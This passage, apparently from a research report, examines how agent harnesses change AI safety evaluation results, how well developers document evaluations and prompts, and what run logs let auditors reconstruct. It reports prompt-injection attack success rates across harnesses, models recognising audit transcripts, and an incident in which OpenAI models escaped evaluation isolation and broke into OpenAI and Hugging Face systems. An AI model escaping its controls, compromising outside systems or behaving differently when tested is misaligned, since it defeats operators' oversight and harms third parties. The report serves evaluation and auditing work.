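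On BBQ, the multi-agent average combines two opposite effects. When the passage did not contain the answer, so that "unknown" was correct, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. When the passage did contain it, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. The critic's instructions may be responsible. In a follow-up, Gringras ran three versions of a four-call chain that differed only in their review instructions. With minimal instructions, every model's BBQ accuracy was less than 4 points from its direct score. With instructions to look aggressively for bias, accuracy fell in all six models, by 2 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mistral Large 2. A few sentences of instructions that no user would see were therefore enough to change a safety score.

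Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models under test. When Opus's results are excluded, the map-reduce loss shrinks to 5.6 points but remains clear, and the small losses from the other two scaffolds are no longer statistically significant. To check for subtler bias towards Opus, for example in how the software formats prompts, someone else would need to repeat the study with different tools.

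### How map-reduce changed the question

Suppose a BBQ passage describes a grandfather and grandson in a phone shop and asks which of them was struggling with the technology. The options are the grandfather, the grandson and "cannot be determined". Map-reduce handles the question in three steps:

1. The first call receives the passage and options and writes sub-questions, such as "Which of the two was more likely to need help?"
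2. Each worker receives one sub-question and answers it in its own words. It never sees "cannot be determined".
3. The final call receives the original question, the options and the workers' answers, and picks a letter.

An evaluator who sees only a harness's input and output would see a multiple-choice question and a letter. Gringras recorded the intermediate calls for 150 runs. Answer options appeared in 75 of the inputs to the first call (some questions had none) and 75 of the inputs to the final call, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers. Every worker did receive wording from the benchmark's system prompt, so an auditor who checked only whether the safety instructions had arrived would not have noticed the missing options.

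Gringras then put the options back into every worker's prompt and compared five models on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. The table shows the number of safe answers.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

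Restoring the options recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. The new prompts also told workers to consider the options, so the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of restoring them. A small comparison with LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, is consistent with this result. In LangChain's version of map-reduce, the workers see the original question, and DeepSeek's BBQ accuracy fell by only 4 points on 50 questions, compared with 28 points on the same questions in Gringras's version.

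The score is therefore lower partly because the question was different. In a separate experiment, Gringras tested the same items with and without answer options. Without the options, the share of safe answers rose from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ and from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy. But software marked the multiple-choice answers against a key, while another model judged the open-ended ones, so a lenient judge could account for some of the difference. Gringras attributes the gap to how the tests measure safety and does not claim that the models became safer.

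Gringras made a similar mistake while testing LangChain and two other toolkits. The software that loaded the BBQ questions left out the answer options, so no model ever chose "unknown", and the toolkits appeared to make every model far more biased. Gringras found the fault only by reading the exact text of the prompts.

### Opposite effects on two models

On the sycophancy benchmark, the share of answers in which Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2% under map-reduce, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The other three models tested each moved by less than 5 points. The average moved by only 0.4 points because the two large changes largely offset each other.

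The sub-questions may explain the split. Opus repeated the user's politics, values or opinions in its sub-questions for 50% of items, and Llama 4 did so for 26%. Opus resisted the user's opinion in 46% of cases when it left these details out, close to its direct score, and in 19% when it included them. Llama 4 resisted in 36% of cases without the details and 12% with them. Leaving the user's opinion out of the sub-questions may remove the pressure to agree, while including it may repeat that pressure in every worker call. This explanation is a hypothesis, because Gringras looked for the pattern only after seeing the results and the two groups contain different questions.

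Anyone building a product on Opus would have been badly misled by the average.

### Why the scaffold explained so little of the variance

In Gringras's data, the type of scaffold explains 0.5% of the variance in outcomes and the choice of benchmark explains 15.1%. In the coding grid from Zhang and colleagues, the harness accounts for 88%. The two studies' figures are shares of different things, so they don't contradict each other.

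Gringras divided up the variance of individual answers, each either safe or unsafe. Most of it, 78%, comes from differences between questions, chance and anything else that the analysis does not separate out. The 88% is a share of the variance among nine averages, and averaging over 100 tasks removes nearly all of that variation. The grid can be put on Gringras's scale. Its harness variance was 16.7 squared percentage points, or 0.00167 when scores run from 0 to 1. A single attempt with a 58.1% chance of success has a variance of $0.581 \times 0.419$, so the harness's share is

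$$\frac{0.00167}{0.581 \times 0.419} \approx 0.7\%$$

An average gain of 10 points between the minimal and full harnesses thus accounts for less than 1% of the variance in individual attempts. Gringras also warns against treating the 0.5% as evidence that scaffolds are safe. DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA varied by 47.5 points across the four setups.

The benchmark's share is large mainly because the four tests differ in difficulty. In direct calls, models gave safe answers to 91% of the BBQ questions but only 34% of the sycophancy questions. Zhang and colleagues used a single benchmark, so their grid has no such differences.

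Long coding tasks also give a harness more chances to affect the result. Gringras's questions take a few calls at most, never fill the context window and give the model nothing to delete. The rule violations in Chen's *Governance Decay* appeared only after compaction, which such short tests would never trigger.

### Agents that can do damage

Gringras's benchmarks are proxies that measure a model's answers about bias, truth and opinion. None of them measures whether an agent would leak a password or delete a database. Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *HarnessRisk*. They gave agents 128 harmless jobs in a sealed environment and hid an attacker's instruction in a file, web page or other material that the agent would come across. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the attack succeeded for the four models they ran in all three harnesses.

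| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9 | 55.2 | 65.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7 | 12.6 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 37.3 | 65.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2 | 26.8 | 14.8 |

Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded more than four times as often in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. MiniMax M3 was 23 points safer than GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw but 14 points less safe in Nanobot. Results varied by only a few points between repeated runs, so this reversal is much better supported than those in the coding grid. Overall, the model still mattered more than the harness. Model averages across harnesses ranged from 24% to 67%, while harness averages across models ranged from 33% to 55%.

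An agent can also avoid harm by failing at its job. DeepSeek finished 94.5% of the harmless jobs in OpenClaw but only 80% in Nanobot, which may explain part of its better safety score in Nanobot. GLM-5.2 finished at least 93% in all three harnesses, so that explanation doesn't work for it. It pointed out the danger in 92% of runs in OpenClaw, compared with 62% in Hermes. Yet attacks succeeded more than twice as often in OpenClaw, so an evaluator who counted warnings would have wrongly ranked it as the safer of the two.

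To avoid mistaking incompetence for safety, *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 212 risky tasks with a harmless twin and counts an agent's safety result only if the agent can complete the twin. It also checks for real consequences, such as whether a planted secret reached an outside server, because an agent's own record may show only that it installed a package. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code completed 92% of the twins and caused harm in 20.9% of the risky tasks that counted. Every risky task contains a trap, so this figure doesn't estimate how often harm occurs in ordinary work.

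Feng and colleagues tested 11 models in five harnesses and found that the choice of harness affected safety more for stronger models. Weaker models were vulnerable in every harness. Starace had predicted the opposite pattern for capability, with the choice of harness mattering less for stronger models.

Some comparisons can't isolate the effect of the harness because the model changes too. *HarnessSafe* (2026) includes a comparison of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, each running a model from its own developer. Attacks succeeded 1.3%, 4.0% and 13.4% of the time, respectively. Customers do use these pairings, but the agents ran with the most permissive settings available for unattended use, so the figures rate each product in only one configuration.

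### OpenAI's research and production harnesses

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity evaluations and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The evaluations lacked the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises computer systems outside its assigned task. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with the production harness and system prompt.

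This is the largest harness effect on safety that any developer has published. OpenAI's technical report on the incident attributes the result to "preliminary experiments" and compares the production setup with the lighter, generic system prompts used for research models. The report names the Codex harness, while the blog post names the ChatGPT harness. Neither gives the underlying rates, the number of runs or the model tested. The rates matter because a 100-fold fall could be from 50% to 0.5% or from 1% to 0.01%, which would leave customers with very different risks.

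OpenAI also changed the harness and the system prompt together. Codex's production prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. If that wording caused most of the difference in safety scores, customers are relying on an instruction rather than an enforced limit. OpenAI looked separately at one control in the harness, Codex's auto-review mode, in which a second model checks actions that need extra permission. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI examined.

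Gertler and colleagues caution that the result applies to that one evaluation and is not a general safety multiplier. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked it. Redwood Research, which investigated the incident with METR, did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming the report's claims was outside the investigation's scope.

Research setups can also make models look safer than they are. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited use by staff in ways the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It concluded that evaluations are most useful when their runs match those in real use in kind and length.

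Testing only the product would also have missed the July incident, because the models did the damage in a research setup. Developers run their strongest models internally before any customer gets them, so an auditor assessing the risk from internal use also needs results from the internal harness.

### What an auditor can test

An auditor with only API access can measure how a model behaves under instructions the auditor writes. For a coding agent, the auditor can often install the product and test the model in the developer's harness. Feng and colleagues ran Claude Code and Codex with the products' own prompts, tools and loops, and recorded every exchange with the model through an intermediate program. This setup is close to what a customer uses, but it misses text added on the developer's servers and settings that differ between accounts. ChatGPT's harness runs on OpenAI's servers, so an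 auditor can't install it, and calling the same model through the API leaves out the harness.

Even with the right harness, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios to probe another for bad behaviour. They ran the tested model inside Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI, which gave it a real product's system prompt, tool descriptions and reminders. They then showed the same model an audit transcript and a real one and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would pick the audit half the time. With the product harness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the audit 21% of the time, up from 9% without it, and the other four models picked it 3% of the time or less. Audits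 are easier to spot when compared with a real transcript than during the test itself, so these results probably overstate how often models realise they are being tested. They still show that a realistic harness removes only some of the clues.

An auditor who has only a research setup can't apply a standard correction to the results, because the harness effects in these studies differ in size and even in direction. The auditor could ask the developer to run the same test with both the research and production harnesses, using the research and production system prompts in each, and to report the rate for all four combinations. This would separate the effect of the instructions from that of everything else. Gringras also recommends measuring what share of the safety-critical instructions reaches each call a harness makes, instead of assuming they all do.

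An auditor needs many runs to confirm a very low violation rate. If the auditor sees no violations in $n$ independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Suppose a model compromised outside systems in 20% of runs in the research harness. A 100-fold reduction would bring the rate to 0.2%, and the auditor would need about 1,500 runs without a violation to support that figure. A hundred runs without a violation would show only that the rate was probably below 3%.

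## Audits of what developers and researchers disclose

To repeat a published test, an auditor needs to know how the testers ran it, including which harness they used. Often the only source is what the testers wrote down. Several groups have scored how much researchers and companies disclose. These scores measure only documentation, so they don't show whether a test was done well.

### Twelve benchmark papers

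Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) explain in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* that their audit began with two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model. The testers had used different harnesses. One was the benchmark's official harness, whose maintainers had since moved its version label. After an afternoon of reading, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi still didn't know which score to cite.

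They went on to score twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks test agents. The other four are static, which means that the model answers questions or writes short programs without using tools. The audit covered five fields:

- benchmark identity, including the version, the tasks used and the version of the grading software
- harness specification, including the harness version, system prompt, tools, stopping rule and test environment
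- inference settings, such as the exact model, how it chose its words, the number of attempts and the date
- cost, in tokens, time or money
- failure breakdown, with a count for each kind of failure.

A paper received 0 for a field if the information was absent, 0.5 if partial and 1 if complete. The overall score is the average score across the fields that apply.

| Field | Agent benchmarks | Static benchmarks |
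|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness specification | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers got full marks for its harness. Seven scored 0.5 because they partly described the harness and tools but did not specify an exact version of the test environment. Researchers usually package that environment as a container image, a copy of the software and files the agent will work with. None of the papers gave the image's content digest, a fingerprint computed from the image that changes whenever the image does. Some gave a tag instead, a label that the maintainers can later attach to a different image. Someone who follows the instructions for OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use, may therefore get a different environment next year.

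Under these rules, a paper that included its whole system prompt but no digest would score only 0.5. So the finding that no paper fully specified its harness is mostly about test environments, and is weak evidence that researchers withheld instructions.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi write that the harness field lowers the average for agent papers. Their scores contradict this, since the average without that field is 0.36. The gap between agent papers and static benchmark papers comes from cost, benchmark identity and failure reporting. Uneven scoring widened the gap in cost scores. The static benchmark MBPP got full marks for reporting the computing power and emissions of training, while SWE-bench got none for reporting training time.

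#### How SWE-bench scored 0.2

The paper that introduced SWE-bench tied for the lowest score. It gives the number of problems, 2,294, and a clear rule for passing, but no version number for the data or the grading software, so it scored 0.5 for benchmark identity.

The researchers had tested models by prompting them for a fix, without an agent, so their paper had no tool list, stopping rule or environment image. The auditors considered marking the harness field "not applicable" but gave it a 0.

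For inference settings, the researchers named the models. They also reported that each model always chose the most probable next token and made one attempt per problem. They left out the date and the software that ran the open model, so the auditors gave them 0.5. They got 0 for cost because they hadn't reported the cost of running the test, and 0 for failures because they discussed mistakes without counting them. The overall score is

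$$\frac{0.5 + 0 + 0.5 + 0 + 0}{5} = 0.2$$

AgentBench, the highest-scoring agent paper at 0.7, received full marks for inference settings even though, like SWE-bench, it omitted a date and the name of the software that ran the open models. The auditors' written rule requires only how words were chosen and how many attempts were made, and SWE-bench reported both. If the auditors had been equally lenient with SWE-bench, it would have scored 0.3.

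#### What the audit can support

One person scored all the papers once. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi estimate that a second scorer could reasonably change two or three entries in either direction. Three half-point changes would move the average for the agent papers by only about 0.04, so scoring disagreements matter less than the choice of papers. The twelve papers are famous and not a representative sample. The full text of two of them failed to load, so the auditors used only the abstract and the project's public files for those.

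Some of the papers are also old. The SWE-bench paper predates most of the harnesses that people now run on the benchmark, and the auditors expect a more recent agent paper to describe its harness better. They scored the papers that introduced the benchmarks, not the later papers, leaderboards and company announcements that report scores on them. The audit therefore can't establish how well developers document the scores they publish today.

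The auditors found omissions but no false statements. They concluded that harnesses should record these details automatically and published a template for doing so.

### Thirty agents on the market

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined products instead of papers. They collected 45 pieces of information on each of 30 widely used agents from public documents and correspondence with developers, but did not test the agents. The information describes the agents as of 31 December 2025, and this was still the current edition of the index in June 2026.

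| What the developer made public | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Detailed records of the agent's actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Scores on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Harness code | 7 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| A system card specific to the agent | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

In a system card, a developer describes a model or product, the tests it ran and the risks it found. The four agents with their own cards were ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Other developers usually relied on documentation for the underlying model, which in most cases was another company's GPT, Claude or Gemini model. That documentation is a poor substitute for a card about the agent itself, because *HarnessRisk* found that changing the harness can change how safely a model behaves.

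Publishing the harness and documenting its safety are separate choices. Claude Code was the only agent for which Staufer and colleagues found information on all eight safety topics, but its harness is closed-source. Alibaba publishes the code of MobileAgent, but the agent has no documented way for the user to stop it.

Knowing that someone tested an agent may also be of little use. HubSpot, which sells business software, reports that an outside firm tried to break into its Breeze agents, but it doesn't publish the method or results. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation, third-party testing or benchmark score for the agent in Comet, Perplexity's web browser. Comet was also among the most autonomous products they examined, and users had few opportunities to intervene once it had started.

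These counts probably understate how much testing developers do, because a blank entry means only that the researchers found no public information. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded and only four sent substantive comments.

### Thirteen model developers

Stanford, MIT and Princeton researchers publish a broader survey of companies. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about subjects such as training data, energy use, testing and usage policies. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and xAI 14.

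The researchers made the test harder, writing 55 new questions and keeping only nine unchanged, so the 17-point fall doesn't show that companies disclosed that much less. But companies also became less cooperative. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

The results about testing are the most useful to an outside evaluator. Twelve companies published capability scores for their main model, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat those tests. Four companies published the results of risk tests they ran before release, and only IBM made its risk tests repeatable. Five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI but not Google, named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks.

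One question is whether a company has disclosed the default system prompt for "at least one distribution channel". A company can therefore pass by publishing its chat app's prompt while keeping its coding agent's prompt private. Anthropic received every point in the category that includes this question, although it does not publish the prompt for Claude Code. Mistral received no points in that category, but in December 2025, after the scoring had finished, it released a coding agent called Vibe whose prompts are public.

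Wan and colleagues used two scorers for every answer, and the scorers agreed 89% of the time. They then sent the results to the companies, whose clarifications and corrections raised the average score by nearly 10 points. The Agent Index got far fewer substantive replies, which is another reason to be cautious about its blank entries.

Scores also depend heavily on the questions. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) gives xAI about 80%, although the company tied for last place in the Stanford-led survey. Safety evaluation and critical risks make up 45% of the Atlas score, while the survey weights its 100 questions equally, and a third of them concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build the model. The two teams also examined different versions of Grok, xAI's chatbot. A company could truthfully advertise the higher score without publishing anything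 about its harness.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral publish

Developers that publish one kind of prompt often keep another private. The table compares chat apps with coding agents.

| Developer | Chat prompt | Coding agent's prompt | Coding agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published, with dated changes | Not published | Closed |
| OpenAI | Not published | In Codex's public code | Open |
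| Google | Not published | In Gemini CLI's public code | Open |
| Mistral | Not published when last scored | In Vibe's public code | Open |

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its chat products, unlike its two largest rivals. In April 2026 Willison called it the only major AI lab that does, but xAI has also posted prompts for Grok on GitHub. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, notes that Anthropic also shares earlier versions but leaves out the prompts for Claude Code and Cowork.

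OpenAI and Google do the reverse. A Codex user can read the harness's basic instructions, including one for GPT-5.5 that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons". Mistral puts Vibe's main prompts in separate text files, so readers don't have to search the code for them.

Changelogs are more common than published prompts, but less informative. All 13 companies in the Stanford-led survey keep one for their main model, but a model's changelog doesn't necessarily cover the harness. Even a harness's own release notes can omit an important change, as Anthropic's did when the company added the hidden date marker to Claude Code. In mid-2025 Willison had to figure out how two major new features of Anthropic's chat apps worked, because the company had announced them only in short Twitter posts. The public history of an open harness is less likely to have such gaps,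 because it contains every change to the published code.

#### A published prompt is only part of the context

Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), the Russian version of its page on that model, presents the published text as the core system prompt for claude.ai and the mobile apps. This wording leaves open that the full prompt contains more. Willison found that the published prompt for Opus 4.7 lacked the descriptions of the tools available to the model.

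Published prompts can mislead a careful reader if they leave out some of the model's instructions. The published prompt for Fable 5 allowed the model to end a conversation with an abusive user after one warning. The prompt for Fable 5.1 doesn't mention ending conversations. Willison had another company's model summarise the differences, and the summary described the old procedure as replaced. But when Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, the reply described a procedure of several attempts to redirect the conversation followed by a warning, and attributed these rules to extra blocks of text that Anthropic adds for particular features, such as memory and web search.

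The model's description of its own prompt is not strong evidence, but it fits the missing tool descriptions. If it is right, Anthropic had moved the procedure to an unpublished part of the prompt instead of removing it. Chat app users can't easily check this by recording requests, as Claude Code users can, because Anthropic's servers assemble the prompt.

Even if a developer published every block, an auditor would still not have the effective context. The Fable 5.1 prompt has a blank that the software fills with the current date and time in each conversation. A coding agent's context also includes whatever the harness and the developer's server add during the session. A published prompt is good evidence of the instructions a developer normally sends, but it doesn't show what a model received at a given step of a particular session.

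#### Harness descriptions in system cards

Developers report many of their test results in system cards, so a description of the harness would be most useful there. The coding experiments showed that a reader needs at least the harness's name, version, prompt, tools, and limits on steps and response length. For models with automatic fallback, the reader also needs to know whether another model answered any of the questions.

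The best available evidence suggests that the cards of 2025 fell short of this. Anthropic and OpenAI both published risk results for the models that Wan and colleagues scored, Claude 4 and o3, but neither released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. Staufer and colleagues found that few safety evaluations tested the whole agent instead of the model alone. Four products had their own cards, which cover the whole agent but may not name the harness behind each number.

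Neither survey graded cards on that point, and both finished collecting information before companies released their 2026 models. OpenAI's two accounts of its July 2026 incident differ on which production harness the company tested, which suggests that the problem persists.

### Reasons for withholding

#### Trade secrets

Competitors can learn from a prompt, especially if they can compare versions. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) argues that changes over time reveal decisions about product design. Changes can also reveal legal worries to anyone who reads the prompt, including opposing lawyers. The Fable 5.1 prompt has a long new section against reproducing song lyrics, and Willison noticed that it appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic.

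Anthropic published the section anyway. OpenAI and Google publish the code of coding agents that compete directly with Claude Code. They evidently consider the risk acceptable, perhaps because they also sell access to the models, which they keep private. A company that builds agents on someone else's model has more reason to protect its harness, which may be the most valuable thing it owns. Even so, Browser Use and the German automation company n8n are among the seven developers in the Agent Index that publish theirs.

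Disclosure may also help sales. In the Stanford-led survey, companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored on average more than twice as high as those that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of the model's risks. IBM's score of 95 is therefore good evidence that a large company can disclose a lot, but it is less informative about whether a consumer company could do so without losing anything.

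#### Abuse

Someone who knows the exact wording of a safety instruction can look for a way around it. Whether this justifies secrecy depends on how the instruction works. Anthropic's published rule on lyrics allows songs and poems first published before 1929, so a user might lie about a song's age. But the rule also requires the model to rely on its own knowledge of the date and to refuse when unsure, so publishing the rule does little to help users get around it. The hidden date marker, by contrast, depended on secrecy.

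Keeping a prompt secret also offers little protection against determined abusers if they can get the model to repeat it. In July 2025 Willison asked ChatGPT in several ways for the prompt behind its new study mode and got the same text each time, which suggests that the text was genuine.

Companies don't apply the security argument consistently either. Anthropic and Google both cited security as a reason for not answering some of the survey's questions, yet both were among eight companies that described how they protect their models from theft. Wan and colleagues judge that disclosure at that level does little or no harm to security. This suggests that developers could publish ordinary instructions and keep only their detection methods secret, though proving that publishing prompts leaves abuse unchanged would take figures from before and after publication.

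#### Prompts that go out of date

Developers change prompts often, so an outdated copy can mislead auditors. In July 2025 Grok began posting antisemitic messages. xAI blamed several instructions, including one that told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison found that this text did not appear anywhere in xAI's published prompt history. An investigator who trusted the public copy would have looked for the cause in the wrong place. An xAI engineer had earlier said the company left its prompts unprotected because users should be able to see what it asks Grok to do, but that policy was of little use while staff had to update the public copy by hand.

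Developers can solve this problem by publishing dated versions of their prompts, so that someone investigating an old conversation can find the core prompt that applied at the time. Anthropic dates each version of its chat prompts and keeps updating them for older models. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian version of another of these pages, has an entry for 9 November 2026 that mentions the newer Opus 5.5. Open harnesses provide a similar record almost automatically, because developers change the public copy when they change the code. Willison recommended that xAI set up its repository to update whenever a new prompt went live.

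#### Legal liability

Wan and colleagues suggest another reason companies stay silent, which may be the hardest to overcome. Capability scores help sell a product, while a published risk result could help an injured customer sue. Disclosures fit this explanation, since 12 of the 13 companies published capability results but only four published risk results when they released their models. A detailed description of the harness could add to a company's legal risk, because it might show that customers were not given a safer configuration that was available.

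## What run records let an auditor reconstruct

To find out what a model received in a particular session, an auditor needs a record of that session, not just a published prompt. The record could come from the user's screen, the session file that the harness saves on the user's computer, copies of the requests sent to the model, the developer's server logs, or exported telemetry (data that the harness sends to the customer's own monitoring system). The table compares these records for Claude Code and Codex.

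| | Screen | Session file | Captured requests | Server logs | Exported telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | No | Incomplete | What the harness sent | Can include text the server added | Only with extra settings |
| Injected reminders | A few, as short notices | Those saved as messages | Those the harness added | Yes, if kept | In raw requests, if recorded |
| Text from before compaction | Usually | Yes, if the harness only adds to the file | In earlier requests | In earlier requests, if kept | In earlier raw requests, if recorded |
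| Model | The one selected, and some switches | Codex names the provider at the start | The one requested, and usually the one that replied | The one that replied | The one requested |
| Reasoning | Little or none | Codex saves some, possibly encrypted | What the server returned | Can be complete | At most what the server returned |
| Permission changes | The current mode | Those saved as messages | What the harness told the model | What the harness reported | Approvals and refusals |

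### The screen and the session file

What the screen showed is the best evidence of what the user knew, so it matters when an investigator asks whether someone approved an action, but it is poor evidence of the effective context.

*Codex CLI Rollout Files* (Vaughan, 2026) treats the session files that Codex saves as the raw evidence for an audit. According to notes by lin-guanguo on a version from late 2025, the first entry in a file gives the program's version, the working folder, the model's provider, a set of instructions and the saved state of the user's code. Later entries hold messages, tool requests, tool results and blocks of reasoning.

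In lin-guanguo's example, the saved instructions begin "Development Guidelines", so they probably came from the user's own file, not from OpenAI. But Codex's code is public, so an auditor can use the version number to look up the basic prompt that shipped with that release. This works only if the user kept the standard settings. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists one setting that adds instructions to a session and another that replaces the prompt Codex uses for compaction.

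Claude Code's session file was less useful in 2025, when, as Zechner found, it lacked even the system prompt.

### Captured requests and server logs

A captured request comes closest to the effective context. Users can record requests with an outside tool such as claude-trace or with a Claude Code setting that saves each full request and reply. Anthropic's administrator guide, *Monitoring*, says this setting is off by default and its simplest form cuts each item off at 61,440 characters.

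That limit is too low for most audits. Liu and Han counted 16,600 tokens of fixed material in every Claude Code call, or some 66,000 characters at about four characters per token. A truncated copy could not hold even that, let alone a long conversation. An administrator who wants complete requests has to use the other form of the setting, which writes them to files on disk.

Even a complete copy can differ from what the model received, because the developer's server may add or remove text. The Claude Code bug of March 2026, for example, removed some.

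The model name in a run record does not prove which model ran. While building their leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced the model served at an address without notice. They also found that services reselling access to many models could serve copies with different levels of compression under one name. Two runs with identical requests may therefore have used different models.

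Only the developer's logs can settle such questions. OpenAI used its logs in 2025 to trace individual complaints about Codex to particular hardware. But the developer may have nothing left to examine for customers with zero data retention.

Claude Code's telemetry can record the ID that Anthropic's server gives each request, which an auditor can use to ask about a particular call. When tracing is on and Claude Code connects directly to Anthropic, it also sends an identifier that links the customer's record to the server's. By default, it does not send this identifier through a custom address, so a company with its own gateway has to turn that on separately.

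### What telemetry records by default

Claude Code and Codex can both export telemetry through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for reporting what a program does. Neither exports anything to the customer until someone turns this export on.

When an administrator turns on Claude Code's telemetry, it records counts, timings and token use by default, but not the user's words. Separate settings add the user's prompts, the model's replies, tool request details, tool result content and the raw requests. The metrics also omit Claude Code's version number by default, although an investigator would need it to connect a problem with a faulty release.

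The telemetry has a field for system prompt text, but Anthropic includes only the text that the customer supplied. A more detailed tracing mode shows a preview of the system prompt, but only organisations that Anthropic has put on an approved list can use that mode for ordinary terminal sessions.

Permission decisions are better recorded. When tracing is on, Claude Code records whether each request to use a tool was accepted or rejected, where the decision came from and how long it took. The timing could be useful to an auditor, because a user who approves a long command in half a second probably didn't read it.

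OpenTelemetry also maintains shared names for the data that AI programs report, so that one monitoring system can read records from different products. These conventions are unfinished. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* still has the status "Development" and advises existing tools not to switch to a newer version by default, so two products can follow different versions.

OpenTelemetry's attribute list includes a field for instructions that the model receives separately from the conversation. An injected reminder is part of the conversation, so it would appear among the messages, where an auditor could mistake it for something the user wrote. The software vendor TrueFoundry notes that the event for recording the full chat history is optional and that not every programming language supports it yet.

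Some users can't get telemetry at all. For Cowork, Anthropic's *Monitoring* limits it to customers on Team and Enterprise plans.

### Faults that only the logs revealed

After testing agents on TAU-bench, a customer service benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues searched the logs and found that one of the benchmark's official harnesses gave the model worked examples that included questions from the test. They dropped every result from that harness.

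The researchers searched transcripts with Docent, a tool in which a language model looks for behaviour that the user describes. They applied it to 1,634 transcripts from three other benchmarks. They also checked a sample of the flagged transcripts by hand, which can reveal false alarms but not problems that Docent missed.

Some of the problems came from instructions that someone reading only the scores would never see. AssistantBench, a test of web research, instructed the agent to return a blank answer if it could not find the information. The harness instructed it to return an answer anyway and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models responded by explaining why they had no answer, and the benchmark graded the explanation as their answer. A low score on AssistantBench therefore partly reflects this conflict.

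In about 40% of failed tasks across the three benchmarks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file. The logs also made it possible to distinguish between failures that receive the same score. An agent that gives up on a flight booking and one that pays with the wrong credit card both get zero, but a customer would much prefer the first.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two failed runs in *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine*. Their software, A²E, records model calls and tool calls from nine harnesses in a common format. In both runs, GPT-5.6-sol had to make pyknotid, a Python package for studying knots, work with a newer version of another package.

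| | Google ADK | LangGraph |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 6 | 22 |
| Work completed | Inspected the code | Changed the code, built and installed the package, and ran its example successfully |
| How it ended | Timed out before changing anything | Timed out before running the tests |
| Task score | 0 | 0 |
| Planning grade | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Score for valid tool calls | 1.0 | 0.0 |

A developer would fix these two failures differently. The first agent kept reading and never started the work, while the second needed more time or a faster way to reach the tests. An auditor can see this difference in the traces but should treat the automatic grades with caution. LangGraph got zero for its tool calls because its last command was malformed, and Google ADK got full marks for six valid commands that accomplished very little.

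The comparison also can't establish that the harness caused the difference, because it covers only one run in each harness. Liu and Han found that repeating a run can change the outcome. Several runs in each harness would show whether Google ADK regularly stalls at this point.

### Assigning decisions to the model or the harness

Even a detailed trace may not show whether the model or the harness made a decision. If an agent requests a web page, gets an error and requests it again, the model may have decided to retry, or the harness may have retried automatically. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate the two.

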